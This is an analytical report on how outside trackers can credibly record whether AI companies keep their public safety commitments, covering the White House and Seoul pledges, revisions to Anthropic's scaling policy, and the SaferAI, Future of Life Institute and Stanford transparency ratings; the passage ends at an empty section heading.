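# Designing credible public track records for AI developers' commitments

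## What a public record of AI companies' promises is meant to do

A public track record of AI developers' commitments shows what the companies promised to do and whether they did it. A commitment, or promise, is a company's public statement that it will do, or refrain from doing, something specified. A tracker, meaning a person or group outside the companies, keeps the record. So far, trackers have mostly been academics and nonprofit groups working from documents the companies publish. For each promise, the tracker records the exact wording, the date, the deadline and the evidence, and gives a verdict: kept, partly kept, broken, not yet due, or cannot be determined.

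### The promises

The oldest large set of promises dates from July 2023, when seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to eight commitments at the request of the Biden administration. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists the commitments, which include having people attack the companies' own models to find faults (red-teaming), protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and reporting publicly on what each major new model can and cannot do. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024. The signatories meant the promises to last until regulation covered the same issues.

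Sixteen organisations signed a second set of commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The text is in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a page in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. As a last resort, it would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

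A safety framework is a developer's policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The nonprofit METR, which tests AI models for such capabilities, proposed the idea in 2023, and the first one appeared that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. By late 2025, twelve companies had one. These frameworks are promises too, often the most detailed a company has made, but the company writes them and can change them on its own.

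The newest promises are only weeks or months old. On 29 September 2026, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), it calls for internal controls on the most capable models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee all of this. The accord had no dates until December, when the companies accepted five deadlines, listed in Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to hold"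 a meeting of the board committee. According to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, in the week the companies accepted these deadlines, several of them and Microsoft also signed ten Dumfries House Principles, which a British foundation drafted after a meeting with King Charles III.

### Why outsiders keep score

A company that breaks one of its promises to a government pays no fine. Trump called the September accord "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it, as Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The 2023 commitments also had no mechanism for monitoring them or reporting progress to the public, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether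 a signatory had done everything it agreed to, done part of it, or announced that it was taking part and changed nothing. Safety frameworks are slightly easier to enforce, since California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, though what counts as a violation is still legally unclear.

The other difficulty is evidence, because mostly only a company's own staff know whether it gave its safety team real authority or locked down its model weights. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance arrangements, rates the accountability of the voluntary commitments as "failing" because companies report on themselves and nobody checks the reports.

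A tracker can make a broken promise visible to people whose opinion the company needs, but it cannot fix either problem directly because it has no power to fine companies or inspect their premises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), which graded the twelve frameworks for the nonprofit SaferAI, lists reputation among several ways in which public assessment may improve what companies do. It cites research suggesting that companies often respond to reputational pressure, particularly where reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. The paper adds that a published score gives later observers a baseline, so they can see when a company loosens its policy.

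Some critics think this is far too little. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, said of the September accord that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the harm. Pascal may well be right about what would work best, but the United States does not yet have those laws at the federal level. Where a law does rely on companies' own frameworks, as California's does, somebody still has to check whether a company followed its framework.

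So a record has to earn its influence, and three tests show whether it does.

A public record is accurate if its verdicts correctly reflect whether companies did what they promised. One partial check is inter-rater agreement, which is how often two people judging the same evidence separately reach the same verdict. Wang and colleagues divided the eight White House commitments into 30 indicators (narrow yes-or-no questions), and two of them independently scored all 16 companies. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores before discussing the rest. This agreement shows that the questions are fairly clear, but the verdicts could still be wrong if both scorers were missing the same hidden fact. Trackers also make simple mistakes. The paper's abstract gives the average score for protecting model weights as 17%, while its results section gives 22.9%. Only the lower figure fits the results section's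 statement that eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks.

A public record resists manipulation if a company cannot improve its verdicts without improving its conduct. Easy ways around this include withholding evidence, wording promises so loosely that nothing could break them, and publishing a document that satisfies an indicator while the practice behind it stays the same. A company can also put pressure on the tracker. A tracker that depends on the companies for money, information or future jobs may come to adopt their views, a problem known as capture.

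Consequence means that somebody acts on the record and this affects the company. The evidence for this is limited. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kogen of an older index, in which Ranking Digital Rights scores technology and telecommunications companies on users' rights. Kogen concluded from internal documents and interviews that the index gave campaigners clear, newsworthy material. That helps campaigners, but a company can tolerate well-informed criticism for a long time.

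### Broken, amended, vague and unproven

Much of the difficulty in judging promises comes from those that are neither kept nor broken, or that only appear to be one or the other.

We can judge a promise broken only if its wording is definite enough to test. The Seoul deadline is a good example, because a company either had published a framework by the French summit or had not. Late in 2025, METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, still listed no framework for Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu AI, all of which had signed in May 2024. A fair tracker would note any framework they published later, but they would still have missed the deadline.

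An amended promise is one that the company rewrites and then honours in its new form. METR's *Published company policies* counts nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023. Rewriting a promise can be legitimate. The Seoul signatories said that their approaches "may evolve", and undertook to explain any changes publicly. Rewriting becomes a problem when the company changes the text without telling anyone, or when the tracker stores only the current wording. Such a tracker would show that a company had kept every promise, even if it had weakened each one the week before it fell due.

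Some promises are too vague to judge. In the seventh White House commitment, the companies "commit generally" to advancing privacy and protecting children, among other things, and a company of any size could probably point to something that qualifies. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point on children for its partnership with two child-protection organisations, while noting that end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Both facts bear on protecting children, but the commitment's wording gives a scorer no way to weigh them against each other. Stelling and colleagues found that most company frameworks also use vague phrases, such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", for steps as serious as pausing development. Fuller frameworks followed in 2026, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still describes them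 as having "weak teeth", in part because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds.

The wording of the December deadlines affects whether a company can clearly miss them. A company that promises to "hire an external auditor" by 31 December has plainly failed if it hasn't hired one by then. But a company that promises to "aim to hold" a board meeting by 31 January can hold no meeting and still say that it aimed to. There is also no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, so a company could hire them on time and still have no completed audit a year later.

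Last, a company may keep a promise without leaving public proof. This is especially likely with a promise to protect model weights, because a detailed account of the defences would help a thief. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on that commitment because the researchers found no public document showing compliance, which does not show that the companies broke the promise. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They defend the scoring rule on the ground that companies which make public promises and profess to value openness can fairly expect the public to judge them by what they disclose. That seems right if the scores are used to measure disclosure.

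When a tracker marks a promise "cannot be determined", it should also say why. The promise may be too vague to check, or the evidence needed to check it may not be public. A vague promise needs better wording, while an unproven one needs someone trustworthy to look at the evidence in private. Without the reason, readers also can't tell a company that is hiding a failure from one that is protecting confidential information.

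### When a record deters

A little algebra helps show how the tests fit together. Suppose a company is deciding whether to break a promise. Let g be what it gains by breaking it, in money or time saved, and L what it loses if the tracker records the promise as broken. Let p be the chance that the tracker records a broken promise as broken, and q the chance that it records a kept promise as broken.

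A company that breaks the promise can expect g − pL. A company that keeps it can expect −qL, because it still runs the risk of a false verdict. Keeping the promise pays better when −qL is greater than g − pL, which rearranges to:

(p − q)L > g

If g = 10, L = 40, p = 0.6 and q = 0.1, then (p − q)L is 20, which is more than g, so the record deters the company from breaking its word. If the company withholds the relevant evidence and p falls to 0.3, (p − q)L drops to 8 and the company does better by breaking its word. With these stakes, the record deters only when the gap between p and q is wider than 0.25, and withholding the evidence has narrowed it to 0.2.

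The table below adds some other ways to fail. All the numbers are invented.

| Situation (g = 10 throughout) | p | q | L | (p − q)L | Deters? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.6 | 0.1 | 40 | 20 | Yes |
| Company hides evidence | 0.3 | 0.1 | 40 | 8 | No |
| Tracker accuses too freely | 0.6 | 0.4 | 40 | 8 | No |
| Tracker counts silence as a breach | 0.9 | 0.8 | 40 | 4 | No |
| Few people act on the record | 0.6 | 0.1 | 15 | 7.5 | No |

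Accuracy is the gap between p and q. Resistance to manipulation is how much of that gap remains when the company knows how the tracker works and tries to narrow it. Consequence is L. A tracker mostly can't control the gain g.

In this model, false accusations do as much damage as missed breaches, because blame gives a company no reason to keep its promises if it expects to be blamed either way. The table's row on silence matters most for AI. Treating every undocumented promise as broken raises p from 0.6 to 0.9, but it raises q more, from 0.1 to 0.8, because a careful company that publishes nothing looks just like a careless one. If the two are truly indistinguishable, p equals q, the left side is zero, and public anger deters nobody, however strong it is. Only better evidence helps, whether the company publishes it or an auditor inspects it. The existing scores can't be used to work out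 p or q, because the scorers never learned what the companies did in private.

Among other things, the model leaves out a company's choice of whether to make a promise at all. In the starting case, even an honest company loses qL = 4 on average by having a promise on the record, and it loses 16 with the tracker that is too quick to accuse, while a company that promises nothing loses nothing. A careless record could therefore lead companies to make fewer or vaguer promises.

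L and g also depend on what rivals do. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that when one developer weakens its standards, the others come under market pressure to follow. That pressure raises g. L probably falls at the same time, because being one of six companies with a broken promise is less embarrassing than being the only one.

The model also treats a company as a single rational decision-maker. In practice, some people in a company want to keep a promise while others find it a nuisance, and a public entry may help the first group win an argument even when the model predicts a breach. Some breaches are accidents that no expected loss would have prevented. The model also assumes that a company can only keep or break a promise, but a company that writes its own promises can change the text before the deadline.

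## Tracking the Seoul commitments while companies rewrite their safety frameworks

The Seoul deadline was 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened. Each company was to set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how it chose them, and give examples of situations that would cross them. In AGORA's copy of the commitments, the signatories also accepted that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached".

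Three groups have checked the results of the Seoul commitments. METR lists which companies published a framework, and SaferAI grades the frameworks. The Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit, did some of both in its Seoul Commitment Tracker. None of them can say much about whether companies follow their frameworks, which is what most readers would want to know.

### Who published a framework

Even the number of signatories that failed to publish a framework varies by source. Late in 2025, METR listed twelve companies with frameworks and six signatories without one. It put two others in a separate group, IBM because it had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung because it had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. Together these are the twenty signatories, the original sixteen and four that joined later. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in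 China* (2025) counts eight that failed to publish, because it includes IBM and Samsung. Six seems too low, since the companies had promised a framework "focused on severe risks" and, by METR's description, IBM's summary wasn't one. Samsung might deserve a "partly kept".

The publication date also matters. Stelling and colleagues, who produced SaferAI's ratings, say all twelve companies fulfilled the promise to publish, but note that xAI had issued only a draft before releasing its final framework in August 2025, six months after the deadline.

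Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025) announced its grades for the original sixteen signatories. Anthropic got the highest, a B-, and six organisations got an F. Ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise, including Meta, which had published a framework, and Mistral, which had not. A reader who sees only the count can't tell these very different failures apart.

The tracker's maker had asked people not to take the grades too seriously, describing them as one opinionated take on how good the written commitments were and, where there was evidence, on whether the company had carried them out. That description of the method is fair, but the press release left it out.

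### How good the frameworks are

SaferAI's approach is much more detailed. Stelling and colleagues scored each of the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept in each area, for instance as a number of deaths from a biological attack. On each criterion, a framework gets 0% if it never mentions the subject and up to 100% if its treatment is exemplary. "We may consider" scores lower than "we will". Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI got 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%.

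These scores are very low partly because the benchmark is meant to be demanding. A more useful figure may be 54%, the score a company would get by copying the best provision any of the twelve had written for each criterion. The median is 18%, so a typical company could triple its score using only provisions its competitors have already written.

The paper gives a quotation and a reason for each of its 780 scores, so anyone who disagrees can see exactly where. It is weaker on inter-rater agreement. One researcher scored three of the four groups of criteria and another scored the fourth, then two more reviewed the results. The review probably caught mistakes, but it can't show how often two people scoring independently would have agreed. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company, which came third. The paper discloses this, and nothing in it suggests that G42 was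 scored leniently, but an independent tracker shouldn't grade a text it helped to draft.

A larger limit is that SaferAI grades only the text of safety frameworks. A company could set its danger thresholds too high to catch anything and still score well for having them. It could also raise its score just by improving the wording, and the paper concedes that public ratings may encourage strong promises made mainly for show.

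Grading only a framework's text also changes the ranking. SaferAI put Meta (21%) just above Google DeepMind (20%). AI Lab Watch, a website that scored companies on a wider range of safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Both rankings could be right, because they measure different things. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework made more explicit commitments, while other raters also counted work such as safety research and model cards (documents that describe a model and its test results).

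SaferAI's own scores are hard to compare over time for a similar reason. *Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Says* (Chow, 2024) reported SaferAI's first ratings in October 2024. Those ratings drew on all the companies' public documents, but the later ones use only the frameworks, so a company could have lost points without changing anything.

### Whether companies follow them

Outsiders know least about whether companies follow their frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that external checks on compliance are limited so far, because most frameworks are recent, companies publish little, and no standardised audits exist. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) reports that Anthropic and G42 have promised to commission such reviews. Anthropic's will happen about once a year and cover "procedural compliance, not substantive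 outcomes". A reviewer could therefore confirm that Anthropic wrote the required safety report without judging whether the safeguards in it work.

Outsiders can more easily track a company's commitment to do something publicly, because they can check it without inside access. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, although the company's framework committed it to sharing evaluation results.

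The dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is less clear. Google released the model in late March 2025 and published a first, short safety report about three weeks later. Google explained at the time that the March version was experimental. In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them and that the model had gone through rigorous safety checks, including some by outside testers.

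Calling the model "experimental" is a weak excuse for publishing its report after release, since the public could already use the model. Google has a better defense in the Seoul commitments. Signatories promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to be publicly transparent about how they did so, but they set a deadline only for the framework. A tracker could therefore fairly record that Google published its report after release, when it was less useful, but not that Google missed a Seoul deadline.

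Sometimes the only evidence of a breach comes from the company. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had fallen short of its own policy in a few ways, including finishing one round of model evaluations three days after the three-month limit and running some evaluations without basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it deserves credit for publishing them. Its new policy also extended the limit between evaluations from three months to six, which Anthropic said would avoid rushed, lower-quality work. A tracker that looked only at the new policy would not record that Anthropic had missed the old limit.

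### How the pause pledges changed

The most important revision concerns what a company will do if it can't make a dangerous model safe enough. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. It sorted safeguards into numbered levels. If a model in training became capable enough to need level-three security (ASL-3) before that security was ready, Anthropic wrote, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

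Anthropic made an exception in a footnote. It "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to act.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February and moved many of the stronger safeguards into a list of industry-wide recommendations. Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It retained its promise to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, defined as those that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one year. The table compares how the two versions apply when Anthropic can't yet make such a model safe enough.

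| Situation | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival is close | Pause | Delay |
| Strong evidence that all close rivals have contained the risk | Pause | Delay until Anthropic matches them |
| A rival presses ahead without safeguards | May lower its safeguards, with a public acknowledgement | May go ahead, with a published risk report |
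| Anthropic can't tell what its rivals are doing | Pause | May go ahead, with a published risk report |

Both versions let Anthropic continue if a rival is reckless. The last row shows the main change. The old wording required Anthropic to stop unless it could show that the exception applied. The new wording lets it continue unless it has good evidence that one of the two situations for delay applies, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell. Williams and Freund similarly write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company used to start from strong safeguards that it might relax, and now starts from weaker ones that it might strengthen.

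Anthropic (2026) explained the rewrite in an announcement the same day. It said its thresholds had turned out to be much blurrier than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. It added that governments had moved slowly and that one company might be unable to build some of the later safeguards alone. In the policy itself, Anthropic argued that if only the careful developers paused, the least careful ones would set the pace.

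Other companies had already attached similar conditions. Google DeepMind wrote in its first framework, in May 2024, that it would pause development or deployment, or add other protections, if a model reached a warning threshold before the safeguards were ready. In February 2025 it added that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, since some safeguards do much less good if only one company uses them. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce the adjustment.

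Meta's February 2025 framework was firmer. Meta committed to stop developing a model that reached the framework's highest risk level if it couldn't reduce the risk, though it would secure such a model only as far as was "commercially practicable". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that by July 2026, outside reviewers for the Future of Life Institute had concluded that all four companies had weakened or dropped earlier pause commitments, which the reviewers called "moving the goalposts". The institute campaigns for much stricter control of AI, so a tracker should check that judgment against the dated texts before repeating it.

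### Amendment or retreat

Anthropic has a good case that it was entitled to change its policy. The Seoul signatories agreed that their approaches could evolve if they published updates with reasons, and Anthropic published its reasons on the day the new version took effect. It had also never promised to keep the policy unchanged. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argues in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. He concedes that people could easily have thought the policy was binding.

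Williams and Freund also argue that the new policy is more honest, because the old one was misleading if it implied that Anthropic would pause while its rivals raced ahead and Anthropic was never going to do so. They also think that using the old exception would have tempted Anthropic to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot. The first argument is stronger, because the new policy also lets Anthropic justify going ahead by comparing its risks with those of its competitors. There is some check on this, since Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report when that comparison plays a major part in a decision.

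The argument for calling the change a retreat is that a pause pledge matters only when pausing would be a serious sacrifice, so a company that withdraws the pledge as that moment approaches removes most of its value. Anthropic's timing invites this criticism. On 10 February 2026, it wrote that it was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4, the ability to fully automate an entry-level researcher's work. Crossing it would have obliged Anthropic to make a documented case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed both the threshold and the obligation. However, Anthropic had just published a report on sabotage risks that addressed some of the same issues.

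In a similar earlier change, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025 so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. It first activated its ASL-3 safeguards that month. Anthropic justified the change by saying that the dangers in question didn't depend much on such theft. That may be correct, but the change still made the promise easier to keep just as it took effect.

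People had also relied on the old wording. Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Williams and Freund, who are more sympathetic, agree that Anthropic let people believe the pledge was binding and failed to correct them. They also worry that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing more in return.

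The Seoul text leaves open whether a company may revise its last-resort pledge not to develop or deploy a model that stays above the risk thresholds. Read literally, it allows this, because the clause on evolving approaches covers everything in the numbered paragraphs, including that pledge. But the pledge would mean little if a company could rewrite it when it would have to stop, and it seems unlikely that the governments in Seoul thought they were getting so little. A tracker should publish both readings and state which one it uses.

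On balance, Anthropic was allowed to make the change, but it weakened the company's commitment. It would be wrong to call the pause pledge "broken" without evidence that Anthropic had trained or deployed a model prohibited under the old wording.

### Recording both

The earlier algebra shows why a tracker can't ignore amendments. Suppose a company that weakens a promise gains g, just as it would by breaking it, and loses M when the tracker publicises the change. It still faces an expected loss of qL from a false verdict on the new wording, so its expected gain is g − M − qL. Keeping the original promise yields −qL, so the company does better by amending whenever M is less than g.

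In the starting case, where g = 10 and qL = 4, the record deters a breach, and keeping the promise yields −4. But if an amendment costs the company only 5, rewriting the promise yields 1, so the company rewrites it. A tracker that treated every amendment as a breach, however, would lead companies to keep bad rules or promise less in the first place.

When a company changes the wording of a commitment, a tracker should close the old entry that day, give it a verdict as of that date, and open a linked entry for the new wording. The link should record whether the change made the promise looser, tighter or just clearer, whether the company gave notice and reasons, and how close the old promise was to taking effect. The evaluation deadline that Anthropic missed by three days would stay on the record as broken, next to the looser rule that Anthropic openly explained. The pause pledge would be marked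 "not yet due" as of the change, unless evidence emerged that a model had already triggered it, and the link would mark the new wording as looser. The separate Seoul entry would stay open, because Anthropic can't end a promise to governments by editing its own policy.

Some amendments clarify a framework or add oversight. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified its definition of the AI research threshold after readers found it ambiguous, and later that month it gave its trust the power to request outside reviews of risk reports. The number of versions is therefore a poor measure of whether a company is weakening its promises.

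To judge a change, the tracker needs the old text. METR now lists each dated version of Anthropic's policy, and Anthropic keeps its own archive, with marked-up comparisons for some versions but not for 3.0. In version 2.2, Anthropic had promised to record "any differences" in a change log. The change log in 3.0 describes that version as a "comprehensive rewrite" and links to the announcement, which omits, for example, that the new policy drops radiological and nuclear risks. A strict tracker could mark the promise "partly kept".

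Draft frameworks are also worth saving. Stelling and colleagues, citing AI Lab Watch, report that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, that Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber evaluations in July 2025, and that the final framework in August omitted the thresholds. A draft isn't quite a promise, but a record with only the final version would not show this change.

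### Keeping the record current

AI Lab Watch was largely the work of one person, Zach Stein-Perlman, who last updated it in September 2025, so its scores predate every rewrite of 2026. Larger groups' ratings also go out of date. SaferAI's paper rates version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, the fifth version in less than five months.

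Rating the frameworks again after every revision would be a lot of work. SaferAI's team read over 100 pages of them and wrote more than 100,000 words of reasons and suggestions. Saving each new version and noting what changed takes much less work, and a small group could probably keep doing this even when it lacks the resources for new ratings. Each score should also list the version it applies to and the date someone last checked it, so that readers don't mistake a rating of an abandoned policy for a rating of the current one.

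## The AI Safety Index and the Foundation Model Transparency Index

SaferAI's scores cover only what companies write in their safety frameworks, while two larger indices cover more of what companies do. For the AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute asks a panel of experts to grade companies' safety practices. For the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a team from Stanford and other universities counts how many of a hundred specific facts each company makes public. Neither index gives a verdict on each promise, but like any tracker, both have to turn uneven evidence into a judgment that a company can't easily dismiss.

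### How the panel makes a grade

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies and uses evidence gathered up to 3 June. It groups the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing. Most of the evidence was public. The institute also sent the companies a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered.

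Seven outside experts then read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in each domain they knew well. They didn't score the indicators one by one, and each reviewer decided how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domains. If n reviewers grade a domain, the calculation is:

domain score = (sum of the reviewers' grades) / n

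overall score = (sum of the six domain scores) / 6

Each domain therefore counts for a sixth of the total, whether it has four indicators, like existential safety, or ten, like information sharing. If a reviewer weighted the indicators within each domain evenly, each existential-safety indicator would count for about 4.2% of the overall grade and each information-sharing indicator for about 1.7%.

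In the table, the third column shows the letter each company would get if the institute rounded its score to the nearest grade.

| Company | Published grade | Nearest grade | Score (A = 4.0, F = 0) | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | D | 0.88 | Yes |
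| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | F | D- | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | F | 0.33 | No |

The institute appears to round down, so Anthropic's 2.66 is a C+, just short of the 2.7 needed for a B-. Rounding down is reasonable, but two of the main findings, that no company scored above a C+ and that three companies failed, depend on it. OpenAI's 2.28 is a C in the institute's table and a C+ in its text. OpenAI had a C+ in the previous edition, so its grade fell according to the table but not according to the text. Even if all seven reviewers had graded a domain, one of them giving OpenAI a full letter more in it would have raised its overall score by 1/42, or about 0.02, roughly what it needed for a C+.

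A more serious limit is that the institute can't verify what companies say and, as it acknowledges, "must assume official reports are truthful". It also doesn't try to judge how much companies invest in protecting their model weights, because they rarely publish this.

The index's evidence sheet on the Seoul commitments lists Anthropic's safety framework as "substantially implemented", meaning that most of its policies and safeguards are fully in operation, and cites Anthropic's own survey answer. It gives Meta's framework the same description and lists OpenAI and Google DeepMind as still implementing theirs. These differences may only reflect how generously each company describes itself, but a reader could easily take them as a finding about which companies keep their promises.

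### What the averages hide

The institute publishes some of the reviewers' comments without names but keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't measure how much the reviewers agreed. A domain score of 2.0 could mean that every reviewer gave a C, or that half gave an A and half an F. The comments show at least some disagreement. On governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there.

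Confidentiality probably makes reviewers more candid, especially academics who work with these companies or whose students may want jobs there. With only seven named reviewers, even anonymous grades might be easy to trace. But the institute could publish how many people graded each domain and how widely their grades varied. That would reveal less about individuals and let readers see whether the gap between two companies was larger than the usual gap between two reviewers.

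Outsiders also can't tell how much weight a reviewer gave each factor. Suppose a company improves its testing for dangerous capabilities and its risk-assessment grade stays the same. The reviewers may have found the improvement unimpressive, or they may have cared more about the lack of independent audits. The written comments help, but they are brief and optional.

### A rater with a cause

The institute also has a political stake in the subject. In February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation, and its projects include a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until the technology is controllable and has public support. Axios noted that several of the panellists share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. One of them, Sneha Revanur, runs the advocacy group Encode.

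The grades may still be right, since people who worry about a danger often know the most about it. One way to test for bias is to drop existential safety, the domain where the institute's views should matter most. No company scored above a D+ there, and panellists called the companies' efforts "entirely inadequate". Without it, Anthropic's overall score would rise from 2.66 to about 2.9, and the top four companies would stay in the same order. So the panel's views on existential risk lower the grades but have little effect on which companies lead.

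Two of the ten indicators in information sharing are harder to defend. One covers whether a company answered the institute's survey, and the other whether it endorsed the statement on superintelligence. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the institute's press release for the previous edition, reported that Z.ai's chief executive had signed the statement.

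The effect on the grades is probably small. With even weights, the two indicators together make up a thirtieth of the overall grade, so moving from an F to an A on both would add about 0.13. That couldn't reorder the top four, but it is far more than the 0.01 that separates Z.ai from Alibaba Cloud, which didn't answer the survey. It is defensible to credit survey answers, because the institute publishes them and the public learns something. But the institute should drop the indicator on banning superintelligence, because a careful company could reasonably oppose a ban, and giving credit for agreeing with the institute's own campaign makes all its other grades easier to dismiss.

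Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises open-source efforts like its own. Mistral releases its models' weights, so customers decide how to adapt them and can add the safety controls they need. It argued that models open to independent scrutiny are a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone.

Mistral has a point about some of the indicators. One covers whether a developer stops users from removing safeguards through further training, which is very hard once anyone can download the weights. No indicator specifically covers releasing weights for outsiders to study. But a company that releases weights can still publish a whistleblowing policy, or a safety framework like the one Mistral promised in Seoul. Alibaba and DeepSeek also release weights, and both scored slightly higher than Mistral.

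The Future of Life Institute's method is open in other ways. It kept 35 indicators from the previous edition, which makes grades easier to compare over time. It also publishes the evidence sheets its reviewers used and gives an address for corrections, so a company can show that a fact is wrong. Its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that more than half the companies now answer the survey, after little or no interest at first, which "shows that they care". But participation has stopped rising. Five of eight companies answered for the winter 2025 edition and five of nine for this one, and xAI dropped out.

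The published method has no stage for companies to review and contest their draft grades. They can supply evidence before grading and ask for corrections after publication, when the news coverage has already appeared.

### Stanford's hundred questions

The Stanford-based team gives companies that chance. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build other products. This is the third and newest edition, published in December 2025. It gives one point for each yes on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the company discloses how much computing power it used for the final training run, or whether it has a policy protecting whistleblowers.

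Seven companies wrote their own reports answering the questions, and the team compiled reports for the other six. Two team members then scored every answer separately. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion. Because most answers earned no point, two people scoring at random, each giving points at about the rate in the draft scores, would agree 57% of the time. Kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement, is roughly 0.75, which is still good.

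Narrow questions can also resolve cases that broad ones leave open, such as Google's late safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. One Stanford indicator is whether the developer evaluated risks before release and published the results at the same time as the model. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI got that point, so Google, which the team scored on Gemini 2.5, did not.

Another rule treats a company that explains why it can't disclose something differently from one that says nothing. A company that rents its computers may not know how much energy they used, but it can still get the point if it says so and names the supplier that has the figure. A company also usually gets the point if it explains that a contract forbids disclosure. Trackers could apply this rule to promises they mark "cannot be determined", though they would have to watch for companies that sign such contracts as a convenient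 way to avoid disclosure.

The average score was about 41. IBM got 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last at 14. The paper gives Anthropic's score as both 43 and 46, but only 46 fits the published averages.

These scores measure transparency, not safety, so a company could get full marks by describing reckless practices in detail. One indicator measures whether a company discloses the commitments it has made to governments, but a tracker would still have to find out whether the company kept them.

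### What contesting the scores changed

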